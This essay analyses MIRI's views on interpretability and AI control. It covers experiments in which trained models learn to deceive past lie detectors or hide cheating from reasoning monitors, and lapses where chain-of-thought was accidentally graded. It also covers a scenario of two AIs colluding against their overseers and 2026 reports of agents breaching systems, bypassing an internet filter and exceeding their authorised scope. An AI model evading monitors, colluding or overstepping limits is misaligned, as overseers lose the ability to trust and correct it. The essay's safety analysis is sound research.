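Interpretability might help people keep an AI on course through the turn, or correct it afterwards. Soares considered this in a follow-up post in July 2022, largely made up of imaginary conversations with other researchers. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. One conversation was with Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, who had gathered 19 arguments for the research in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. The list includes arguments that interpretability could reveal misalignment, help laboratories coordinate, improve the feedback people give a model, and become part of training itself.

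The imaginary Nanda asks only what would happen if people got a lot of interpretability. Soares answers that it would be great, but would solve the hard problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI after the left turn. The AGI would need a design that made it unusually easy to aim at a concept people chose. And the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding to aim it.

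He was sceptical of all three. In reply to a different proposal, he imagined someone scanning the brains of mammals as they evolved and coming to understand the visual cortex quite well. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the same scans explain very little of its reasoning about topology. He also thought an AI might gain new abilities by some means other than gradient descent, much as people learn from books and not through their genes. Its makers might then see a bad thought and be unable to train it away.

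Meeting the conditions about aiming requires being able to fix a system. The 2026 experiments are mildly encouraging on this point. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" suggests that people who can read a thought can sometimes edit it too, but it changed only one fact in one answer. The edit in the blackmail experiment made the model behave worse. Neither result is close to giving a system a goal that it will keep as it becomes more intelligent.

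Soares nevertheless said better tools would help even if they met none of his conditions, and he "full-throatedly" endorsed putting more effort into them. He expected them to make some other plan more effective once someone had one. He complained that most newcomers to alignment were working on something other than the hard problem, and named interpretability as an exception. In the same post he quoted Bensinger's opinion that understanding AI systems was the field's "big bottleneck", and said he liked Bensinger's response.

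He thought the work lacked ambition because the researchers seemed to be aiming at targets they could reach, rather than at understanding a mind well enough to rebuild it in the time available. He would count the more ambitious attempt as a real effort to solve the central problem even if he had little hope for it, because he wanted to see many different attempts.

Nanda's list includes possible answers to the charge that a warning is useless. One is that an audit could persuade every leading laboratory to stop, leaving no careless rival to carry on. In the comments on the list, Shah said this would require several things to go right at once. He was therefore more excited about using interpretability during training, where it might help produce a better model, although he did not think people had to choose between the two uses.

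### Grounds for trusting an AGI

In November 2022 Soares asked readers to imagine that they are about to switch on an AGI and are at least 50% confident that it will carry out a pivotal act and end the danger in a good way. He then asked how they could know this, and sorted the existing proposals into three rough groups.

| What the confidence rests on | Why Soares thought it would fail |
|---|---|
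| People have checked the AGI's plan and are sure that it will work | They can't judge a plan powerful enough to end the danger |
| People understand how the AGI thinks and which options it considered | They train minds without building them, and know little about what goes on inside |
| The AGI has done many similar tasks safely | No safe task is similar enough, and an AGI may notice that it is only practising |

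He called all three approaches doomed, but thought the case against understanding the AGI's thinking was the weakest.

He also thought that checking an AGI's plan would soon require checking the thinking behind it. The plan might be to build a laboratory, run experiments, and decide what to do next based on the results. Nobody can review those later steps in advance because the AGI has not worked them out yet. To approve the plan, people have to trust how the AGI will think when it chooses those steps, and what it will regard as good.

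In the September chat, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could come to believe that an AGI was aligned before they dared to read its arguments. Soares's least hopeless answer was that they might understand how it thinks. This is the best case for interpretability that either of MIRI's leaders made in these texts. Such understanding takes far more than a detector that finds one bad thought, because people would have to know that the AGI had never considered killing anyone as a solution to any part of its task.

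The exercise assumes that the first AGI systems will be able to overpower the rest of the world. Soares admitted that he couldn't picture a slower, smoother transition in detail, and so was not a good person to ask what would justify confidence in one. In a smoother transition, a record of safe work on similar tasks would presumably be stronger evidence than he allowed.

### Shah's unlimited oversight

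In the question session that MIRI held in March 2022, Shah had offered a much more hopeful view of what understanding could achieve. As a thought experiment, he said that with unlimited capacity for oversight, people "could just understand everything about the AI system and reengineer it to be safe". He did not expect this to happen, but used it to show that a sufficiently powerful oversight process would solve alignment.

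Matthew Gray, who was asking why the participants reasoned about the future so differently, disagreed. He imagined seeing everything about how an AGI was thinking but not understanding himself. He would not know whether the AGI was aligned with him, because he would not know which of his conflicting wishes it should serve. He guessed that Shah would call this the user's problem and not part of alignment, and Shah confirmed it. Shah also admitted that people who completely understood an AI's program might still fail to predict its long-term behavior, though he thought they would be fine.

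Gray compared Shah's claim to saying that an infinitely good engine would give you a perfect car. Shah found this unhelpful because he could easily describe a car with a perfect engine that crashes when the steering fails, but he struggled to describe a disaster in which the overseers knew everything the AI knew.

Gray then suggested three ways oversight could fail. The overseers might have to review every action so closely that their AI could not compete with other people's. They might find a plan so attractive that they approve it before discovering what is wrong with it. Or they might find the fault and start to correct it, but someone steals the code and runs the bad plan because it is good enough for the thieves. Gray wanted a way to build a good AI rather than a way to examine an AI's proposals and reject the bad ones.

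Shah replied that he had never claimed unlimited oversight would be competitive, and that he had meant to leave theft aside. He restated his claim more narrowly, saying that powerful oversight would deal with the technical problems of outer alignment (training rewards what people really want) and inner alignment (the resulting system pursues what training rewarded). He also asked why the overseers had not noticed that the AI was making the plan look attractive, and whether they could simply investigate every plan thoroughly.

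Gray still doubted that any realistic amount of oversight would solve either outer or inner alignment. Outer alignment could fail because overseers who only reject bad proposals could still accept a terrible one that looked attractive. His only objection on inner alignment was how much work it would take to check everything. He did not find that objection very compelling and expected to think of a better one.

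The discussion ended without agreement. Shah suggested dropping the point, which he called a throwaway reference. He normally used it against people who believe that everyone is certain to die because a malicious superintelligence can outwit any oversight process.

The argument is fair for that purpose, because a process that knows everything the AI knows is by definition hard to outwit. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. Shah describes people understanding the system and then re-engineering it, and Yudkowsky had denied that they would know how to re-engineer it. Unlimited understanding might well include that knowledge, but a real laboratory might not understand enough to have it before its rivals catch up.

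### The pauses of 2026

Two companies have since stopped some of their work after warnings about their own models. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

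OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

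Most of these warnings came after the agents had already acted, so nobody had to look inside a network to get them. The incidents are therefore evidence about how companies respond to a warning, not about interpretability. Yudkowsky claimed that a careful laboratory would stop and a rival would carry on. The pauses fit the first half of that claim, and they contradict the separate claim that a warning changes nothing.

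The evidence on rivals is thin. Google announced a new model, with restricted access, within a week of OpenAI's September pause (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026). One company's pause therefore did not stop the industry, but this doesn't show that Google ignored a danger, since a fault in OpenAI's models may not exist in Google's.

The events somewhat favour Yudkowsky on repair. OpenAI restarted its largest run after weeks of work on its controls, and about three weeks later an agent got around one of them. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that the company had not yet found a way to make its models reliably stay within bounds. But a few weeks is not long, and exceeding instructions is a much milder fault than planning to kill everyone.

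OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). A safeguard may be a better filter around the model or a change in what the model tries to do. Only the second would be a repair in Yudkowsky's sense.

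## Would the tools still work on a system trained to pass them, or smarter than its readers?

A laboratory that has a detector of dangerous thoughts can try to use it to fix the model, by penalising the model whenever the detector fires and training until it no longer does. Olah had considered something similar. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, good tools would let people give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself.

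Yudkowsky thought that training a system to pass a detector of unaligned thoughts would partly ruin the detector. In item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, the list he published in June 2022, he wrote that such training selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He also worried that a system smarter than its readers might think in concepts that people lack, so they could read its thoughts correctly and still misunderstand them.

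### How training can hide a thought

Suppose an AI keeps a company's accounts, and a detector fires on the pattern of activity the AI shows when it conceals a loss. If training penalises the AI whenever the detector fires, gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction reduces that penalty. The penalty falls if the AI stops concealing losses, but also if it keeps concealing them and comes to represent this as tidying the books, in a pattern the detector doesn't recognise. This can happen without the AI knowing about the detector or wanting to fool anyone.

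OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a related effect in *An Alien Mind* (2026). A model may start with generally well-meaning thoughts, but training that pushes it hard enough towards very difficult goals can teach it to bend those thoughts to fit whatever achieves the goal, as people also do.

Training a system against a detector could leave more dangerous systems undetected than using the detector only as an audit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a training method can produce 1,000 different systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 90 of the dangerous ones and no safe ones. A laboratory that only audits discards the 90 flagged systems, which leaves 10 dangerous systems among 910. Suppose another laboratory instead trains the flagged systems until they pass, and half become safe while the other half stay dangerous but become undetectable. It then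 has 55 dangerous systems among 1,000, and the detector flags none of them.

| Use of the detector | Systems kept | Dangerous systems among them | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Audit only | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Training signal | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

The 55 are the 45 systems that learned to pass and the 10 that the detector missed from the start. Training has removed almost half of the danger. But the detector now flags nothing, so a laboratory that relied on it would conclude that all 1,000 systems were safe.

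The assumption that does the work is that half of the flagged systems learn to hide. If h is the share that do, training leaves this many dangerous systems:

$$10 + 90h$$

If h is zero, training is slightly better than the audit, and the laboratory doesn't have to discard anything. If one of the 90 systems learns to hide, 11 in 1,000 are dangerous, nearly the same rate as after an audit. If more than one does, the audit is safer. Yudkowsky did not estimate h. He wrote only that training would "partially" have each effect, so his argument gives the direction of the harm but not its size.

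### How often training hides the problem

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the idea on language models. They used about 65,000 short scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, while the deceptive one says that all is well and usage is up 12%.

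Cundy and Gleave imagined a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them, and expensive reviewers, who catch it. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive reviewers see, so a model does best by telling lies that the detector misses. Some of the trained models did this, deceiving the user more than 85% of the time, while others became honest. Honesty was more likely if the detector was accurate, if training penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, and if the model had less freedom to try out its own answers. With a training method that allowed little such freedom, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

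So h is not fixed, and a laboratory can influence it. The result is evidence against the view that training on a detector always backfires, though Yudkowsky's wording allowed for a mixed outcome. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because the models were small and had already learned to be honest before the experiment. A penalty for drifting is also harder to maintain when the purpose of training is to make a model far more capable.

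The detector also measured how the original model reacted to each answer, not what the newly trained model was thinking. The evasive models had learned to write lies that looked true to another network. This is quite different from learning to hide their own thoughts, which Yudkowsky had in mind.

Cundy and Gleave discuss an earlier experiment that came closer to this. Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor.

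Further training can sometimes partly restore a monitor's ability to catch cheating. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to cheat on programming tasks without showing it in its reasoning. It cheated on 86% of the tasks, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its final answer easier to predict, without using feedback from any monitor. Afterwards, the model cheated on 27% of the tasks, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating.

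Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85 tasks in 100 to about 17. Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less rather than revealing more of its cheating in its reasoning, and the monitor still missed more than half of the cheating that remained. The researchers could measure this because they had extra tests that exposed the cheating regardless of what the reasoning contained, but nobody would have such a test for an AI that was waiting for a chance to take over.

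### Leaving the detector out of training

The simplest reply to Yudkowsky is to use the detector only for audits. This answers item 27, which applies only if somebody trains the system against the detector. But the laboratory then can't use the detector to train away the problems it finds, only to learn that they exist.

An audit is also much less useful if most systems are dangerous. If 900 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous and the detector again caught nine in ten, 190 systems would pass, including 90 dangerous ones. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of how rarely training goes right should not put much trust in a pass.

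A laboratory can also train against its detector without meaning to. If it changes its training method after every failed audit and stops when a model passes, it may have found a method that makes safe models or one that makes models the detector can't read. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) warns that if researchers found deception and changed their training to avoid it, they would have no reason to believe it was gone rather than undetectable. They could instead rerun the old method from a new random start, but few companies would want to pay for the same expensive training again after learning what went wrong.

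### The laboratories' rule and their accidents

OpenAI has tried to apply this reply to written reasoning. Pachocki described a rule of training models on the results of their reasoning but not on the reasoning itself, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He said the company hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure in the long term. A secondary aim was to stop others from training their own models on it.

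Researchers outside OpenAI share the concern. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with Shah, Nanda and Hubinger among them.

Companies have found the rule hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes several lapses (CoT means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). A technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the system that scored it in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of its training. With an earlier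 model, Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure at all.

Redwood Research guessed that one person could, in a couple of weeks, have built a process that caught most such errors. It acknowledged that Anthropic had reported the errors openly and that its safety case did not rely much on written reasoning. The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake.

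OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to search its past training runs for such cases, and found that automatic graders had seen the reasoning of some recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant.

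Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) largely accepted this. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry was about a change that such scores would miss. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one affected run in a thousand, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

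This is a small-scale example of item 27, and it shows why the argument is hard to test on a real product. If an investigator finds no bad thoughts in a model, the model may be harmless, or training may have hidden its worst thoughts.

A company that made no mistakes could still lose readable reasoning in other ways. Redwood Research pointed out that training a model to write acceptable answers can also change its reasoning, and that a new model trained on an older one's output may inherit its faults. These effects might well matter more than the accidents did. Shorter reasoning takes less compute, but Anwar and colleagues found that training a model for brevity made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow, even with no monitor involved. Their method for countering this recovered 56% of the loss on one set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

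Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. He thought these difficulties were not necessarily insurmountable. OpenAI has added monitorability scores to its published reports on several older models, so outsiders can at least compare those models with new ones.

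### More than one detector

A laboratory could train against one detector and keep a second one for the audit. In the invented example, training leaves 55 dangerous systems that the first detector misses. If the second detector catches nine in ten of these, five or six remain among about 950 systems. That is better than using a single detector only as an audit. If the two detectors' errors are independent, using both only as audits would be safer still, leaving one dangerous system among 901.

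How much it helps to combine tools depends largely on whether their mistakes are independent, as with Nanda's mix of imperfect methods. A disguise that gets past one detector may also get past the other, and then all 55 systems would pass. Using several tools therefore weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't refute it.

A model's written reasoning and its internal activity are at least different kinds of evidence, and Pachocki wanted to combine monitors of both. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) likewise describes monitoring reasoning as one layer among several, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code reviews.

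*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a sufficiently difficult problem. A model that needs several written steps to plan a theft can't hide the plan by leaving them out. This is a good reason to doubt that h is always large, but it becomes weaker as models learn to do more without writing, which Pachocki reported they were doing.

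### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022) responded to "AGI Ruin" the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He stated most of the disagreements without arguing for them.

He accepted the general principle behind item 27. He doubted that people could build any reward that they would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible. That doubt applies to a reward based on a detector's verdict. He was most hopeful about training in which the source of the reward becomes smarter along with the AI. For the AI accountant, the detector would have to learn about "tidying the books" as fast as the accountant did.

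But Christiano objected to what Yudkowsky concluded from such points. Training against interpretability tools is only one way to use them, so a flaw in that approach does not show that the research will fail. Future researchers will have many approaches to choose from and need only one that works. He complained that Yudkowsky readily imagined a future AI finding some way to cause trouble, but did not as readily imagine future humans finding a way to stop it.

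He also thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how much researchers could come to understand, and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". He agreed that the problem seemed hard and that many people were unreasonably optimistic. He might have sympathised with the same claims if Yudkowsky had made them with moderate confidence.

This limits the argument but doesn't answer it, because Christiano did not describe a use of the tools that would work. But he was right that people could study the problem before it became fatal. Yudkowsky had doubted that many problems of superintelligence would show up in weaker systems. Christiano replied that researchers could study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned. Researchers have since done a little of this in the experiments with lie detectors and hidden cheating, using models too weak to threaten anyone.

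Hubinger thought a complete answer would be a "robust-to-training" tool, one that still gives correct results after people train a model on its output. If such a tool showed that a model cared about gold coins, and the model's makers trained it until the tool no longer showed this, the model would really have stopped caring about gold coins. In June 2022 he considered progress towards such tools "essentially nonexistent".

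He expected that making tools withstand training would depend on understanding how training works. Researchers who know why gradient descent changed a particular weight can check whether the change made the model easier to read or exploited a flaw in the tool. He also wanted tools that could answer questions about a whole model, such as whether it has a certain goal anywhere, and not only explain selected parts. If tools could do both, at least for models that were not trying to deceive anyone, he would start to believe that a solution to alignment was within reach. In one narrow setting, Cundy and Gleave's most accurate detectors came close to withstanding training, since models trained with them became honest.

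### Thoughts without human words

Yudkowsky's argument about smarter systems applies even if they aren't trained to pass the tools. In item 33 he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He said nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, partly because its numbers were hard to read and partly because what lay behind them would probably not translate well into human thinking. In item 28 he added that a powerful AI considers options people would never think of, so people can't check all of them.

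Suppose an engineer from 1850 can read the thoughts of someone today who plans to paint watch dials with radium so that they glow in the dark. He finds the word "decay" and thinks of rotting wood. He has read the word correctly, but he would still approve a plan that poisons the painters. A more accurate reading would not help him, because he lacks the physics. He could learn it, but that would take time and a teacher he had reason to trust.

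Christiano called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" about this. He argued that an AI might learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, and that its scientific knowledge might come from explicit reasoning that human scientists would recognise. It might also transform the world while understanding many areas less well than people do, because it is fast and cheap. If so, people would share most of its concepts when they most need to read its thoughts.

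He did not deny that the problem could arise. In a footnote he listed difficulties from a report by the Alignment Research Center. One was that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people would not recognise the tampering even after a very long examination. Another was that even AI systems trying to help might inevitably understand things about the world that people don't. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how soon the problem would matter.

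The evidence from 2026 fits Christiano's view of present systems better. Anthropic's "spider" experiment suggests that at least some of a model's working concepts are ordinary human ones. But the lens can return only words from the model's vocabulary, so it can't show how much of the model's thinking uses concepts that have no name.

### Help from weaker AI

An AI too weak to be dangerous might explain a stronger one's thoughts to people. It could read far more than people can, and perhaps teach them an unfamiliar concept step by step. Christiano expected AI systems to be useful for alignment research well before they were catastrophically dangerous. He also thought people could check such work, since verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field of research and development.

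Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this in item 35. He imagined one AI designing molecular machines while another checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let the design through. In a simpler version, the designer hides code in the design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The AIs would then be working together against the people who thought they had set them against each other.

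Christiano thought early AI systems would be too messy to reason about each other's code in this way. He also doubted that their incentives mattered much, because people could search for an AI that raised compelling objections to other systems' proposals and train it to do that well. This is a reasonable answer to the bargain, but somebody still has to judge which objections are compelling. The earlier difficulty then returns, because an AI trained to persuade that judge may learn to raise objections that only sound right.

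The bargain also needs a very capable checker. Yudkowsky noted that a checker of human intelligence could not verify the designer's commitment, and that only a superhuman one would recognize the hidden code. A weak checker therefore can't be bribed this way, but it may not understand the thoughts it is supposed to explain. A laboratory might handle this by having each AI check one only slightly more capable than itself. That limits the argument from unfamiliar concepts, provided that no single step is too large, as Soares's sharp left turn would be.

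Christiano first wrote that AI systems might make human work on alignment obsolete before they understood much of the world better than people do. He withdrew the claim after a commenter doubted it, but he still thought the systems might contribute a lot.

Redwood Research was less confident about the AI systems of 2026. It observed that they mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, and thought they would probably miss errors like Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning. Pachocki nevertheless wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. He doubted that people, without the help of more powerful AI, could soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models behave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI may therefore have to rely on the automated researcher before it has a theory it can use to check that researcher.

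## Did MIRI's view change what funders did?

There is no direct evidence that MIRI's view changed what funders did. Funders paid for a fair amount of interpretability research between 2021 and 2023, but none of those discussed here is known to have cited MIRI's recommendation as a reason. Investors had already financed Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals on interpretability, before MIRI's leaders published their praise of Olah's work.

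A grant write-up that cites MIRI would be good evidence of influence, as would a funder's later recollection that Yudkowsky or Soares had persuaded them. A change in a funder's giving after MIRI's statements would also be some evidence, if nothing else explained it better. MIRI published the September chat on 11 November 2021, and Soares wrote his line about "all possible dollars" on 29 November. Before those dates, a funder could have acted on these views only after hearing them in private.

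### Interpretability funding from 2021 to 2023

| Date | Funder and recipient | Amount | Share for interpretability | Could MIRI's published texts have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Investors in Anthropic | $124 million | Not stated | No |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy's request for proposals | Up to $1 million per project | One of four subjects | No |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy's grants from that request | $14.5 million, later $15.7 million | Not stated | Only the choice of grants |
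| 2022 | Investors in Anthropic | $580 million | Not stated | Possibly |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy to Northeastern University | $562,128 | All | Possibly |
| 2023 or later | Longtermism Fund to Harvard University | $110,000 | All | Possibly |

The table leaves out the FTX Future Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funded AI safety in these years, so it is not a total for the field. MIRI may have had more influence on one of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a sensible place to look, because much of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who took part in MIRI's dialogues.

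Anthropic's investors put in $704 million over the two rounds. That money funded the whole company, and most of the company's costs were unrelated to interpretability. But if Anthropic spent even 1% of the money on interpretability, that was $7 million, about ten times the two university grants in the table combined.

It is harder to say how much of Open Philanthropy's $15.7 million went to interpretability. Open Philanthropy lists five interpretability researchers among 23 recipients. If all 23 received the same amount, interpretability got about $3.4 million, and at the usual limit of $1 million per project it got at most $5 million. (An earlier version of the list, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), has slightly different names and the lower total.)

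The Harvard grant has the fullest public explanation. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended it to the Longtermism Fund. According to Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas would use most of the money to set up a computing cluster and hire students or other junior researchers. They hoped eventually to build a dashboard showing what an AI system believes about its user and about itself. Longview had reviewed their past work and plans and asked other researchers for their opinions. Nothing suggests that any of those researchers worked at MIRI, though it is possible.

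### Open Philanthropy's request

Open Philanthropy's request for proposals is the best test of MIRI's influence, because it came in the same autumn as MIRI's statements and the funder had to choose which subjects to support. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the request, published it in late October 2021 and gave applicants until 10 January 2022. Its four subjects were interpretability, measuring risks, giving AI systems better human feedback, and making AI truthful.

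Open Philanthropy had chosen the subjects well before then. When it asked for comments on a draft, it warned that it was "unlikely to add or remove research directions at this stage". One reader asked whether comments were due by 15 September, so the draft was public before that date. Another comment already named interpretability as one of the subjects. MIRI's recorded exchanges with Tallinn and with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy began on 18 and 20 September, too late to have put interpretability on the list.

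Olah (2021) wrote the interpretability section himself, and in it he distinguished problems that a company can test for from problems nobody has thought of. Programmers catch many unforeseen problems in ordinary software by reading the code, and he wanted auditors to be able to do the same with a neural network. His example was CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers found units in it that responded to mental health, pregnancy and religion, among other personal characteristics. One that responded to Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. People who tested models for bias mostly looked at race and gender, so they could easily have missed several of these.

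He acknowledged that much work remained. Researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of the units in InceptionV1, the network they understood best. The largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model. He hoped researchers would find large-scale patterns that simplified the task, as they had with curve detectors, where one explanation covers every orientation. In early vision, such patterns had made some circuits up to 50 times simpler. As an example of a great success, he imagined finding that a model did all its social reasoning in 0.1% of its units, so auditors would know where to look for an attempt to mislead them.

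That is close to Yudkowsky's question about whether an AGI is plotting, but Olah did not need Yudkowsky to suggest it, since he had described audits for dangerous goals in 2019. He did not cite MIRI in the request, although a footnote on AI systems that behave well only during training refers to a paper by Hubinger and others. Hubinger was working at MIRI by 2020. The footnote is the closest thing to a sign of MIRI's influence in these funding documents, and it concerns the danger, not the choice of interpretability as a response.

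MIRI's statements could still have affected which proposals Open Philanthropy funded, since it planned to decide by late March 2022, four months after Soares's announcement. But any effect is hard to see. Five of the 23 recipients were in interpretability, compared with eight in truthful AI and seven in human feedback. Perhaps fewer good interpretability researchers applied, but these figures give little reason to think that Open Philanthropy was trying to give the field all the money it could use.

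The Northeastern grant can also be explained without MIRI. It funded research on large language models by David Bau, who had already received money through the request. Beckstead and Bergal had written in October 2021 that they might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants.

### Christiano's comments

Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's main opponents in the dialogues, responded to Olah's section within about a week. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), he wrote that he "basically totally" agreed with the request. He was far more interested in this kind of research than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit for championing it since then. He cautioned that his comments were off the cuff and that he was no expert.

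Christiano's simplest reason for supporting the research was that it could give people a much clearer warning. With a reasonably complete account of how a network was thinking, they could see if it behaved well only because they were watching. He thought such a warning "may or may not be enough" for people to fix the problem. He also expected that if people trained a model not to appear to think certain thoughts, gradient descent would find a way to hide them. Yudkowsky published the same two worries in "AGI Ruin" seven months later. Christiano was more hopeful because many other uses of the tools would put less pressure on a model to hide anything, and because researchers could learn a great deal from models too simple to hide their thoughts.

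Christiano disagreed with the request mainly about scale. Beckstead and Bergal were particularly interested in proposals for applying interpretability to larger models. Christiano thought researchers should mostly not worry about that yet, because they rarely understood even a small piece of a network well. He expected that once people knew exactly which steps led to a good explanation, computers could repeat those steps on the largest models using few resources. He would change his mind if researchers explained many small circuits without the work getting easier.

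Christiano illustrated this with the handmade curve detectors from the Circuits programme. When the researchers switched off the network's own curve units, its accuracy fell by 3.3%. Replacing them with handmade units recovered about half of the loss. Christiano considered this the right kind of test, but he wasn't satisfied with half. The sample was small enough that the result could be partly noise. Switching off units might also disrupt a network so badly that even a crude substitute would recover half of the loss. He wanted a replacement that worked at least as well as the original. The researchers' version ignored colour, for example, and he thought they could get much closer by spending more time on it.

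He recommended finishing the work on curve detectors as a strong candidate for a first project in applied alignment. In 2021, growing interest in alignment and a "consensus about the centrality of interpretability" made him less worried than he would have been a few years earlier that nobody would appreciate such hard work.

Christiano's comments can't explain why Open Philanthropy chose interpretability, since he wrote them after the request came out. They may have encouraged people to apply, as the deadline was still two months away. They also show that Christiano, an influential researcher who rejected much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, had reached a view of Olah's work similar to Yudkowsky's, largely because of Olah.

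Soares's announcement at the end of November links to Christiano's comments, so Soares presumably knew that Open Philanthropy was already offering money for Circuits-style research when he wrote that it deserved every dollar it could use. In this case, the visible connection is that MIRI's endorsement followed the funder's request.

### The funders who took part in MIRI's dialogues

Soares listed Tallinn, Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the participants in the dialogues. All three had influence over large donations, and they had ample opportunity to hear what MIRI's leaders thought of interpretability.

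Cotra joined two discussions in September 2021 about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Karnofsky commented on a later discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky about AI predictions and human intelligence. In December, Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky's criticism of a method for estimating when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. MIRI's summaries of these exchanges do not mention funding for interpretability. Cotra or Karnofsky may have raised it in a passing remark that the summaries omitted, but it clearly wasn't a main topic.

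Asya Bergal's index, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), credits Cotra as a co-author of the request for proposals' section on human feedback, but not of the one on interpretability.

Tallinn had a longer exchange with Yudkowsky in September about the transparency of AI systems. He asked how an AI that was openly plotting against its makers would begin to hide the plot. Yudkowsky said people might be able to watch this happen if the AI's thoughts left traces they could read, but that this was far beyond anything they could do with GPT-3. If they ever achieved it, he expected them to handle the later steps a little better too. He also described a worse case, in which the makers had only attractive visualisations that couldn't show whether the AI was plotting. He suggested persuading sceptical machine-learning researchers by asking them what would happen if transparency never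 improved.

An investor could reasonably have concluded from this that better tools were worth paying for. But Tallinn had already led Anthropic's first funding round, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company, and that round was announced in May, almost four months before the exchange (Anthropic, 2021). He also joined the second round in 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency company FTX. Tallinn was adding to an existing investment, so his joining that round is weak evidence that Yudkowsky had changed Tallinn's mind.

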